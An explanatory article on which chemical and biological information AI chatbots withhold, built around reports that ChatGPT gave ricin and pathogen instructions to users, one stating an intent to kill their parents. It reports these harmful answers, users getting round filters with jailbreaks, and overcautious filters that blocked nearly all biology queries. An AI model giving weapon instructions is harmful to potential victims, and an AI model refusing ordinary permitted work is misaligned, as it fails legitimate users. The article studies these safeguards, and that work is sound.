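# Ricin, airborne pathogens and chatbots: which chemical and biological information safeguards withhold, and why

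## What people asked the chatbots, and the terms needed to understand it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, including chemistry and biology. Some knowledge in these fields could help a person poison someone or start an epidemic, so the companies that build chatbots train and filter them to withhold it. They usually classify it as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the common grouping of weapons that can cause mass casualties. Deciding which chemical and biological knowledge to withhold is difficult because doctors, vaccine makers and toxicologists need much of this knowledge for their work. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had sometimes given such dangerous information to people who asked for it.

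### What the Journal reported

The Journal learned that "hundreds" of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl's article for the technology site Gizmodo, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). The newspaper's sources were current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons.

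CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), which covers the report, lists four kinds of request: creating toxins (poisons made by living things), getting pathogens into the air, engineering a measles virus that vaccines would not stop, and making ricin, itself a toxin, which international treaties ban. Ricin may be listed separately because of one exchange. Early in 2026, a user asked ChatGPT how to make ricin and added that the purpose was to kill their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions, according to *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), an article in a South Korean national daily.

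The accounts differ slightly on dates. Pearl places the requests in "last summer", meaning 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes them as arriving since that summer. So does 이 (2026) in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, which counts from when OpenAI improved ChatGPT's abilities. The ricin exchange fits only the longer period.

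Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", in the Journal's phrase. CybersecAsia's opening lines read as if all the hundreds of people who asked had received workable instructions, but the article also notes that users who asked dangerous questions did not all get the same level of answer, and that the exact number of cases is undisclosed. It could be a handful of conversations or a large share of them.

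OpenAI employees also described some of the instructions as simple enough for someone with high-school biology, but outlets report this remark differently. The Decoder reports that such a student could follow the guides, while another outlet reports that the student could understand them and carry them out. The second claim is stronger, because many people can understand instructions and still fail to carry them out. Nobody in this coverage describes a test in which novices tried to act on the answers, so the safer reading is that the employees were judging how clear the text was.

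OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. US law does not require it to do so. The company told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release, that it can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information, and that it refers queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. The bans support the claim about detection, at least for these accounts. They are weaker evidence of disruption, because a banned user still has any answers the chatbot already gave.

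The most important unknown is what the users wanted. 이 points out that nobody has confirmed whether they were preparing crimes or trying out the system. Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying ordinary use by members of the public rather than organised testing, but also notes that the newspaper does not fully explain how anyone spotted the queries. The person who mentioned their parents did state a murderous purpose, though people also type such things to provoke a chatbot. None of these accounts links a conversation to a poisoning or an outbreak. "Hundreds" counts only the users who came to someone's attention. It is a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but it leaves out anyone OpenAI missed.

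### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and toxins

A chemical weapon injures or kills people with a toxic substance, such as the chlorine and mustard gas used in the First World War. It harms people who breathe in, swallow or touch the substance, and they don't pass the harm on to others except through traces on their skin and clothing. The amount of the substance and how far it travels therefore limit the number of victims, though that number can still be large. In 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

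A biological weapon causes disease with a living agent or a virus, which, unlike a chemical, multiplies inside its victims. Only some of these pathogens spread from person to person. The bacterium that causes anthrax rarely does, and the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made seventeen others ill. Smallpox does, and by the usual estimate natural outbreaks killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended the disease. The number of people a contagious pathogen puts at risk depends on how easily it spreads, how many people are immune and how fast health services react, rather than on how much of it an attacker has. This sets the request about vaccine-resistant measles apart from the others, because measles is among the most contagious diseases known and is controlled mainly by vaccination.

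Toxins are poisons made by living things, such as plants, bacteria and some animals, but they are not alive. They do not multiply or spread from person to person, so their effects are like those of other poisonous chemicals. GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use technology, places toxins such as ricin between improvised chemicals and complex biological agents.

OpenAI said that most of the queries concerned poisons, but the number of queries is a poor measure of where the greater risk lies. Poisoning threatens the people within the poisoner's reach, perhaps one household. It is a serious crime, and one that a single angry person might actually attempt. A request about a contagious virus has a far worse possible outcome but, for most people, a far smaller chance of leading to any harm.

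The request about airborne pathogens concerns a means of delivery, unlike the others, which concern the agent itself. Specialists use the term aerosolisation for putting a substance or microbe into the air as particles that people can inhale. It can apply to chemicals, toxins and pathogens, and it directly affects how many people one release could reach.

### What the two conventions prohibit

Two treaties deal with these weapons, and nearly every country belongs to both. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. In Article I, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for the hostile use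 of such agents. It doesn't mention use itself because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but member states have since agreed that the convention bans it too.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and it required states that owned them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, checks compliance and sends inspectors to chemical plants.

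Both treaties cover toxins. The biological convention names them, "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies even to a toxin synthesised in a laboratory without any living organism. The chemical convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. This definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin, so it includes a poison from a plant seed as well as a nerve agent from a factory. Pathogens do not meet it, so they fall under the biological convention alone.

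Neither treaty bans any pathogen or toxin outright; what is allowed depends on the purpose. A hospital may keep bacteria for diagnosis, and a drug company may work with a toxin, as long as the types and amounts fit a peaceful aim. This rule works fairly well for governments and inspectors because they can examine a facility, its stocks and its records. A company that runs a chatbot has much less information. It sees a typed question, the user's earlier messages and perhaps a stated reason that it cannot check.

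The treaties also bind states, and apply to individuals only through the national laws that each member must pass. They do not specify what a chatbot may explain. A designer can start from their categories, but must decide separately how much discussion of a banned weapon to allow. People may have ordinary reasons to ask, such as studying the history of gas warfare at school or wanting to know what ricin is after seeing it in the news.

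### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

Much of the information at issue is already available in libraries and on the web. In April 2026, the New York Times reported that chatbots had given scientists advice on creating biological weapons, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies acknowledged continuing risks, however, and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

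Whether the argument holds depends on what a chatbot adds to the public material. A search engine returns a list of documents, and the user has to pick out the trustworthy ones, understand the jargon, notice where accounts disagree and work out how they fit together. A chatbot does much of this work. It combines material from many texts into one answer, explains it at the level the user needs and adapts it to the circumstances the user describes. It also answers follow-up questions for as long as the user asks them, and according to the Journal, ChatGPT gave out its instructions "patiently".

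Analysts who looked at transcripts of this kind saw the same advantage. According to GNET, chatbots help users combine scattered open sources and check whether an idea is feasible, which reduces uncertainty and raises confidence, especially among people who already have some background. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, worries about the combination of scientific guidance and strategic planning, as reported in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. In coverage of the Journal's report, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies large-scale risks from AI, said that a terrorist group with skilled staff could use a chatbot to work out why an experiment had failed and improve the next attempt. A search engine is poor at this because no web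 page describes that group's particular failure.

Chatbots make mistakes, and they state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a user without training may not be able to tell the difference. Experts in the coverage of both newspapers' reports stress that a biological attack still takes specialised knowledge, controlled materials and repeated laboratory practice. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks by providing fast, tailored knowledge or simply make existing information easier to find.

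### Uplift, dual use, refusals and jailbreaks

The dispute is over *uplift*, researchers' term for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other sources open to them. Pearl gives an example from a New York Times story about the Nigerian insurgent group Boko Haram. Its members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, and later used such motorcycles in an attack. The advice apparently worked, but a decent book on off-road riding would probably have served as well, so the uplift may have been close to zero.

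The experts' description of ChatGPT's answers as "deadly accurate" also leaves out what the user could have found without it. An accurate answer gives little uplift if it repeats an easily found text, while a modest hint may give a lot if it addresses the one point where somebody is stuck. Uplift also varies with the person, so a safeguard that suits one group of users may do little about another. The remark about high-school biology suggests concern about novices, whereas some of the specialists in Ynetnews' article thought chatbots especially dangerous when used by trained scientists and other skilled people.

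Information is *dual-use* when it can be used for both legitimate work and harm. Botulinum toxin, for example, causes a paralysing illness, but doctors also inject tiny doses of it to treat muscle spasms. Virologists study how measles might escape a vaccine so that they can keep the vaccine working. Most questions about these subjects come from students, clinicians, novelists and curious people, and may be worded almost the same as questions from someone who intends harm.

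The most direct safeguard is a *refusal*, in which the model declines to answer. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but every refusal rule also blocks some innocent people. If a nurse asks how ricin poisoning looks in a patient and the model declines to answer, that is a *false refusal*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, so as not to block health researchers. That could reflect a commercial firm loosening its safety rules, a sensible concern for medicine, or, quite possibly, both.

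A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model answer something its safeguards should block. It differs from a failure to refuse, where the user simply asks and the model answers. The Journal's cases seem to include both. The Journal attributes some of the answers to users who got round the filters, but hundreds of people are unlikely to have all been skilled at that. The distinction affects how a developer should fix the problem. If a model answers an undisguised question about making a poison, its developer has defined the blocked category wrongly or trained the model badly on it. If the model refuses the undisguised question but answers a disguised one, the category may be sound and the enforcement weak.

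## Deciding which information is dangerous enough to withhold

A developer has to define a category of requests before it can train a model to refuse them, and "chemical and biological weapons" is too loose a definition. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary guidance on AI risks, proposed "CBRN information" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as one category of risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, objected that this was both too broad and too narrow. The category would include general facts about the bacterium that causes anthrax, which add little risk. It also included "dangerous biological materials", a phrase that could cover both a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction and a virus that could start a pandemic. But it left out things an AI model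 might do besides giving information, such as running automated laboratory equipment. The Center recommended treating the four kinds of weapon separately and starting with the most severe harms.

### Five criteria

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied the idea to the life sciences and suggested how to judge whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. Designers of chatbot safeguards face a similar decision about whole classes of answers. The main criteria are how many people could be harmed, how much an answer adds to what people can easily find, how much skill it replaces, how many people could act on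 it, and what medicine and defence would lose without it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranks threats partly by expected damage, which is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) quotes an International Monetary Fund projection that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. At that cost, even a 1% yearly chance of a comparable event means expected damage of $280 billion a year. The company therefore ranks pathogens that could cause a pandemic above chemical weapons. A chemical campaign would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, and the authorities would have chances to detect it before then. Anthropic leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis for now, because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does.

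Lewis and colleagues argue that information should count as high-risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. That test needs a baseline, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses a world where attackers have only the kinds of tools that existed in 2023. A fixed date is useful because, if a developer compared each new model with the chatbots already on the market, every release might seem to add very little even while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

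Information can also substitute for training or experienced colleagues that an attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous because they save an attacker the most work. So safeguard designers cannot judge an answer's danger by how alarming it sounds. A dry remark about laboratory technique may help a poisoner more than a lurid description of a poison's effects. It takes specialists to tell which information is hazardous, and a public list of the hardest pieces would itself be a hazard.

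How dangerous information is depends on who could use it. The same information may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state but harmless in the hands of a would-be terrorist who has no means of using it. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, publishing something easy to discover does little damage, since they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing it can do more damage, because most of them might not work it out alone. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is much closer to the second situation, so its designer has reason to be stricter than a journal editor would be about the same fact.

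Withholding information has drawbacks too, including for safety. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their work without its genetic sequence, because they thought no existing antitoxin would stop it. As a result, fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins. The secrecy may well have delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than feared.

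### How the criteria conflict

Poisons are generally easier to use in an attack than contagious viruses, but they can harm fewer people. The two threats can be compared by expected damage, but only if someone can estimate the probabilities. Anthropic says that it sometimes makes rough estimates and at other times reasons informally. It also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless AI might change that pattern. Biological attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so their high priority depends heavily on the belief that AI could make them easier.

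The conflict between replacing skill and serving medicine is harder to avoid, because much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from replacing skill. A student stuck on an experiment wants the same patient explanation as a malicious novice would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from drug development. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

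According to the same announcement, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor with biology, so it launched the model with an automated filter that sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which in its tests cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. The filter still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

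By Anthropic's later standard, most of what it blocked at launch did not need blocking. The launch decision may still have been right, since Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But some uncertainty always remains, so this argument is easy to overuse. Anthropic reported how many fewer requests the new filter diverts, but not how many dangerous ones it still catches, writing only that it would "generally" catch them. Both figures are needed to judge whether the filter blocks the right requests.

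### The Fink report and its seven experiments

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study how terrorists might misuse biotechnology. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), became known as the Fink report. The committee worried that someone might steal dangerous agents from a laboratory or use published results and techniques to create new ones.

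It named seven "experiments of concern", which are those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect
- help an agent evade diagnosis or detection
- enable the weaponisation of an agent or toxin

Rather than ban this work, the committee proposed that the biosafety committees already operating at some 400 US institutions review and approve it. The National Research Council preferred better communication between scientists and government to prohibiting areas of research. The committee also recognised that controls on American researchers alone would have little effect, because biological information and tools had already spread worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching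 resource, describes the report as the most influential document on biosecurity since the September 11 attacks.

Its main lesson for chatbot designers is that they can define a category by what the work would achieve, regardless of the organism. A filter that checks only for the names of notorious pathogens would block a history essay that mentions one and miss a dangerous request about an obscure microbe. But the seven categories deal mostly with changing pathogens, which takes skill. They don't cover making a known poison by a known method, except where that counts as weaponisation, so a filter based only on these categories would miss many of the queries OpenAI saw.

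A biosafety committee reviews a written proposal from a named scientist and can ask for changes before the work starts, whereas a chatbot has to respond within seconds to someone it usually cannot identify. Fixed lists leave gaps even for laboratories. Lewis and colleagues describe a US policy that covered research only if it was one of the seven experiments and used an agent from a specified list. They point out that work outside those terms could easily produce hazardous information.

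### Defining a category by stage

The subject can also be divided by the steps between an idea and an attack. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, does this. In the planning phase, a malicious actor forms an idea, gathers information and may design changes to a pathogen or toxin. In the physical phase, the actor acquires materials, produces the agent and turns it into a weapon. The remaining steps are release, exposure and, if the agent is contagious, further spread. In practice, people go back and repeat steps, especially when an experiment fails.

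Chatbots help mostly with planning, but their answers can concern any stage, and a user can return for advice when something goes wrong later. Designers can therefore define a category by both substance and stage. A model could freely discuss ricin's history, its effects on the body and the care of poisoned patients, but refuse to explain its production. A rule based only on the substance would treat all these questions alike. Other categories depend mainly on the stage, such as aerosolisation, where a rule has to work even when the user names no particular agent.

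A stage narrows down what a request is for but doesn't show why the person wants it, because, as Batalis notes, the underlying science is the same whatever its purpose. It does show which other protections might apply. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and disease surveillance can detect an outbreak early. A chatbot's refusal is one of several obstacles, and it matters most where the others are weak.

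Batalis also found that policymakers often cite biological risk without agreeing on which outcomes they want to prevent. Without that agreement, they cannot set priorities or test a safeguard properly. A company might report that its filter blocks 99% of harmful biology requests, but the figure means little unless the company says what it counted as harmful.

### Anthropic's threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, how they would do it and what help they would need. Anthropic summarised its own in the 2025 safeguards report, after consulting outside specialists including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The model focuses on people with a basic scientific or technical education who are trying to obtain or make a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects such a project to take weeks or months and a non-expert to need dozens of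 answers.

Because of this assumption, Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, and particularly on those that leave the quality of the answers intact. Someone who needs dozens of good answers gains little from a trick that works only once or makes the answers vague and unreliable. An occasional lapse is therefore more tolerable, since the attacker would soon be stuck again.

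Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards protect less well against harms that need only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than the ones it has studied. It "provisionally" left brief exchanges out of its main analysis, though it conceded that a novice might quickly get a detailed plan and then carry it out without further help. The company kept the same assumption in its February 2026 risk report, and again said it could not be confident about it. Its filters are meant to stop short requests too, but Anthropic is less sure how much they reduce the risk in those cases.

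In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but objects that an attacker may have only one or a few obstacles left, in which case one conversation might be enough. This seems right for people who already have some training. The threat model's assumption that attackers need dozens of answers fits a complete beginner best and becomes less safe the more a person already knows.

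A focus on universal jailbreaks also fits poisons badly, because the user who asked ChatGPT about ricin apparently needed only one exchange. Anthropic's threat model deals with catastrophes, so a poisoning in one household lies largely outside it. That is a reasonable limit for a company deciding where to put its strongest protections, but other rules have to fill the gap. For poisons, the important measure is how often a chatbot answers any one dangerous question, because one answer may be all the person wants. A system could resist universal jailbreaks very well and still do poorly on that measure.

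### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic assesses known weapons separately from novel ones, which an attacker would have to design. For known weapons, its concern is that a model could give individuals or small groups with limited resources roughly the abilities of an expert. For novel weapons, it is concerned that a model could help a better-resourced team, perhaps one with its own experts, much as a group of world-class scientists would. The February risk report describes novel weapons as potentially far more damaging than COVID-19, but rates such an outcome as highly unlikely, because someone would have to attempt such a weapon, succeed in making it and then release it, deliberately or by accident.

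According to thezvi, the August edition put rough numbers on these steps: a 1–10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, partly because Anthropic itself cites evidence that secret state programmes already exist. He adds that even a 1 in 50 risk would make prevention very important. The estimates differ by a factor of 400, so they are a weak basis for a precise rule.

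Requests about known weapons resemble one another, so a filter can learn to recognise them, but help with a novel weapon might look like ordinary advanced biology. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to all the uses that might contribute to a novel weapon, because it feared holding back beneficial research and doubted whether any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. When it launched Fable 5, the company was much more restrictive and blocked nearly all biology. It said this was partly because sophisticated actors might disguise harmful work as ordinary research.

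Anthropic's assessment of novel weapons still depends heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the company's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need. According to the review, that conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. A later model might not share these weaknesses, so a developer has to repeat the assessment with each release.

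thezvi also doubts that the two groups of attackers separate so neatly. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from help with known weapons because they could make them anyway. He replies that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it. A group that could succeed in three years may never start, but might if the work took three months.

### The objection that everything is already public

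If an attacker can find the same facts in a library, a refusal seems to inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone. Batalis offers support for this objection, noting that much of what a chatbot provides is also available in laboratory guides, teaching materials and videos for people at every level. Scientific papers are especially detailed so that other researchers can repeat the work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made the same argument in their April 2026 reply to the New York Times.

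Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that an advanced model, unlike a website, may sort reliable sources from misleading ones and help when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. Unlike an expert, a novice almost by definition cannot do these things without help, and may not even know which of two conflicting instructions is wrong.

Bostrom adds a reason to withhold information even when it includes no instructions. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that would work. Drawing attention to a particularly effective one shortens the search, even if every fact about it is already published. He calls this an *attention hazard*. A model that helps someone choose between methods may therefore do harm without revealing anything new.

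The reply holds only if the model is capable enough. A 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans people wrote with a chatbot and those they wrote with the internet alone. In Anthropic's later trials, people with access to Claude wrote markedly better plans than those without it, though the trials tested only written plans. By August 2026 the company had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". The objection was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now, and will probably continue to weaken as models improve.

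Refusing to answer many basic questions, such as what ricin is or how doctors recognise anthrax, protects nobody, because the answers are short encyclopaedia entries that need no selection or correction. Such refusals can also do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea suggest to an adversary that it is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about public disputes over whether a paper should have been published. A designer can let a model give the encyclopaedia answer but have it refuse to help a user choose a method or find out why an attempt failed, even if every fact in that help is in print somewhere.

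## Why toxin production is a category: the case of ricin

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the dangerous queries concerned poisons, and coverage of the report names ricin. Ricin also appears in criminal cases year after year, although it has killed very few people in those cases. Safeguard designers therefore have to decide whether to base a rule about ricin on its reputation or on the harm it has caused.

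### Why ricin keeps coming up

Ricin comes from the castor plant, which farmers grow for its oil and gardeners for its large leaves. The plant is legal in most countries and a common crop in parts of India, according to *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, a November 2025 commentary by the terrorism researcher Animesh Roul for MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi. People considering a nerve agent probably realise at once that governments control the ingredients. With ricin they see no such obstacle, and may conclude, usually wrongly, that the remaining steps are just as easy.

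Ricin is also famous. In 1978 an assassin used it to kill Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian dissident living in London, in an operation widely attributed to the Bulgarian and Soviet secret services. The television series *Breaking Bad* later featured ricin repeatedly in its plot, so many people who could not name another plant toxin have heard of this one. MP-IDSA calls it a "scare chemical" and notes that it often appears in manuals that al-Qaeda and Islamic State channels circulate. Some people use only the name, evidently expecting it to frighten others. A man from New Albany, Ohio, pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials. According to the Justice Department, he had mailed nearly 50 letters containing a white powder that he sometimes called ricin.

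An angry person can also imagine poisoning a relative with ricin, acting alone and telling nobody, whereas starting an epidemic sounds like work for a laboratory or a government. The user who asked ChatGPT about ricin and mentioned killing their parents fits this pattern, if the threat was real.

The same things attract people who mean no harm, such as television viewers and gardeners with small children, so asking about ricin is only weak evidence that someone intends harm. A request for help making it is much stronger evidence, because few people with harmless reasons for asking need that help.

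### Ricin in law

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, and applies the strictest controls to Schedule 1. The *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the treaty, lists ricin in Schedule 1 along with sarin and mustard gas. The only other toxin on any of the schedules is saxitoxin.

The treaty's guidelines help to explain why ricin is in Schedule 1. One consideration, according to the OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the substance as a chemical weapon. Several governments studied ricin for military use in the twentieth century, and MP-IDSA cites UN inspectors' findings about Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s. The listing thus partly reflects what states have tried to do with ricin, which is a poor guide to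 how many people a lone poisoner could harm.

Even Schedule 1 allows legitimate work. India's law on the convention, published by its National Authority CWC, lists research, medical and pharmaceutical uses among the purposes the treaty does not prohibit. Scientists have tried to turn ricin into a cancer treatment and have worked on vaccines against it. Private individuals have much less freedom. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to ban individuals and non-state groups from making or possessing chemical or biological weapons, and many countries treat doing so as a serious crime.

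The United States also regulates ricin as a "select agent", its term for pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Federal Select Agent Program currently covers 63 agents and names ricin as a common example, alongside the anthrax bacterium and the smallpox virus. Laboratories that work with select agents must register with the programme, which reviews the full list at least every two years.

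Within that list, the government applies extra security to a smaller group called Tier 1. Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that an expert panel chose candidates for the group by scoring all 82 agents and toxins then on the list against 20 criteria. These included the ability to cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, the ease of spread between people, and any past or current interest in using the agent as a weapon. HHS and USDA (2012), the US health and agriculture departments, included ricin in their published list but did not mark it as Tier 1, and it remains outside that group. Plotters had already shown plenty of interest in ricin, so presumably it scored lower on the other criteria.

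A developer who copied the convention's schedules would therefore put ricin in the strictest class, while one who copied the American tiers would not. The schedules set out what states must declare to inspectors, and the tiers set how closely laboratories must guard what they hold. Neither list was designed for deciding which questions a chatbot should answer.

### The record since 1978

The usual summary of ricin's history is that more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s have caused no mass casualties. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), the GNET analysis of chatbots and toxins, repeats this figure and credits it to MP-IDSA, where Roul dates the incidents from 1978 to 2025.

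Roul describes about a dozen of the cases and mentions only one death, Markov's. In 1995, American courts convicted members of the Minnesota Patriots Council, an extremist group, who had acquired ricin as part of an alleged plot to kill law enforcement officials. In 2013, two people sent letters containing ricin to President Barack Obama and other officials, and nobody died. German police arrested an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

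The count is less precise than it looks, because Roul neither lists all the cases nor explains what qualifies as an incident. He includes a 2003 plot in London, where police announced that they had found ricin. Later laboratory tests found none, and the jury convicted only one of the men on trial, of conspiring to cause a public nuisance. If other entries are like this one, fewer than 40 plots involved actual ricin. But the count would also leave out any poisoning that nobody recognised.

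Even a perfect count would not prove that mass casualties are impossible. If an outcome never occurs in 40 independent attempts, its chance per attempt could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Even that calculation overstates what the evidence shows, because many of these people wanted to kill one person or frighten an official, and their cases reveal little about what a group bent on mass murder could do. Most of them also acted before capable chatbots existed. The record supports the view that ricin has been a poor weapon for mass killing, but it does not show whether better advice would change that.

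Cases have continued in 2026. On 10 September, police in Hastings, Michigan, began investigating ricin contamination at an apartment complex. *Arrest made in ricin exposure case in Hastings* (Delaney, 2026) quotes the prosecutor as saying that many residents had to leave their homes and that the case temporarily disrupted a hospital emergency room. A count of deaths would not include these harms. The residents have since returned, according to *A 24-year-old man is accused of making ricin inside a Hastings apartment* (Spidel, 2026), and the accused man faces a charge that carries up to 20 years in prison.

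In October a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin. Salley (2026) reports in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges* that he faces up to 15 years in prison if convicted. One charge falls under the federal ban on biological weapons, and the other concerns possession of a toxin by a "restricted person", a legal category that includes people with certain criminal convictions. The charges are unproven, and no report connects the case to a chatbot. The case shows that people are still prosecuted over ricin, and that American prosecutors treat it as a biological weapon even though the international schedules class it as a chemical one.

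### The Gujarat plot

On 8 November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad whom they accused of planning to use ricin for Islamic State. They identified two more suspects from his call records. According to MP-IDSA, early investigation indicated that the doctor was in contact with a Pakistan-based operative of the group's Khorasan branch and had scouted sensitive sites in three cities.

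This is one of the few cases in which an investigator has linked a toxin plot to a chatbot. According to Ynetnews, the investigator told the New York Times that the suspect, a doctor, had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance. Alexe cites a separate assessment by the firm Indago Technologies, which found that the doctor had used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to research materials and suppliers. The two accounts agree, but both may rely on the same police investigation.

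Neither account includes what ChatGPT told him. It may have refused, repeated an encyclopaedia entry or given him real help, and each would imply something quite different about OpenAI's safeguards. He also used search engines, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot added. Because he was a trained physician, his case cannot show how much a chatbot would help a novice. It is better evidence that someone police suspect of terrorism thought a chatbot worth consulting.

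Nobody was poisoned, but accounts also differ on how far he got. MP-IDSA describes India's first confirmed seizure of ricin meant for such a purpose, but places the arrest at an early stage of the plot. Alexe reports that investigators concluded he had not yet obtained any ricin. Alexe's version is more specific and fits the early arrest, so it is probably more accurate.

Indian commentators drew opposite lessons from the arrest. An analysis in the Deccan Herald described it as an intelligence success but also as a sharp escalation of potential risk, because terrorists were exploring more lethal technologies. Roul doubts that any terrorist group in the region could use ricin effectively for mass killing. He thinks such groups would find it useful mainly for assassination and spreading panic. The commentators disagree mainly about what might happen next. A failed attack in 2025 is poor evidence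 of how a better-advised attempt would go several years later, though people have been predicting such an attempt for decades.

### The Charlotte lawsuit

In November 2026, a man from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court, alleging that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" his estranged wife's attempt to poison him (KNST, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). He says he fell severely ill in July 2025 after consuming drinks at home, and later found a handwritten note in which his wife listed prescription drugs, some of which she had labelled "lethal".

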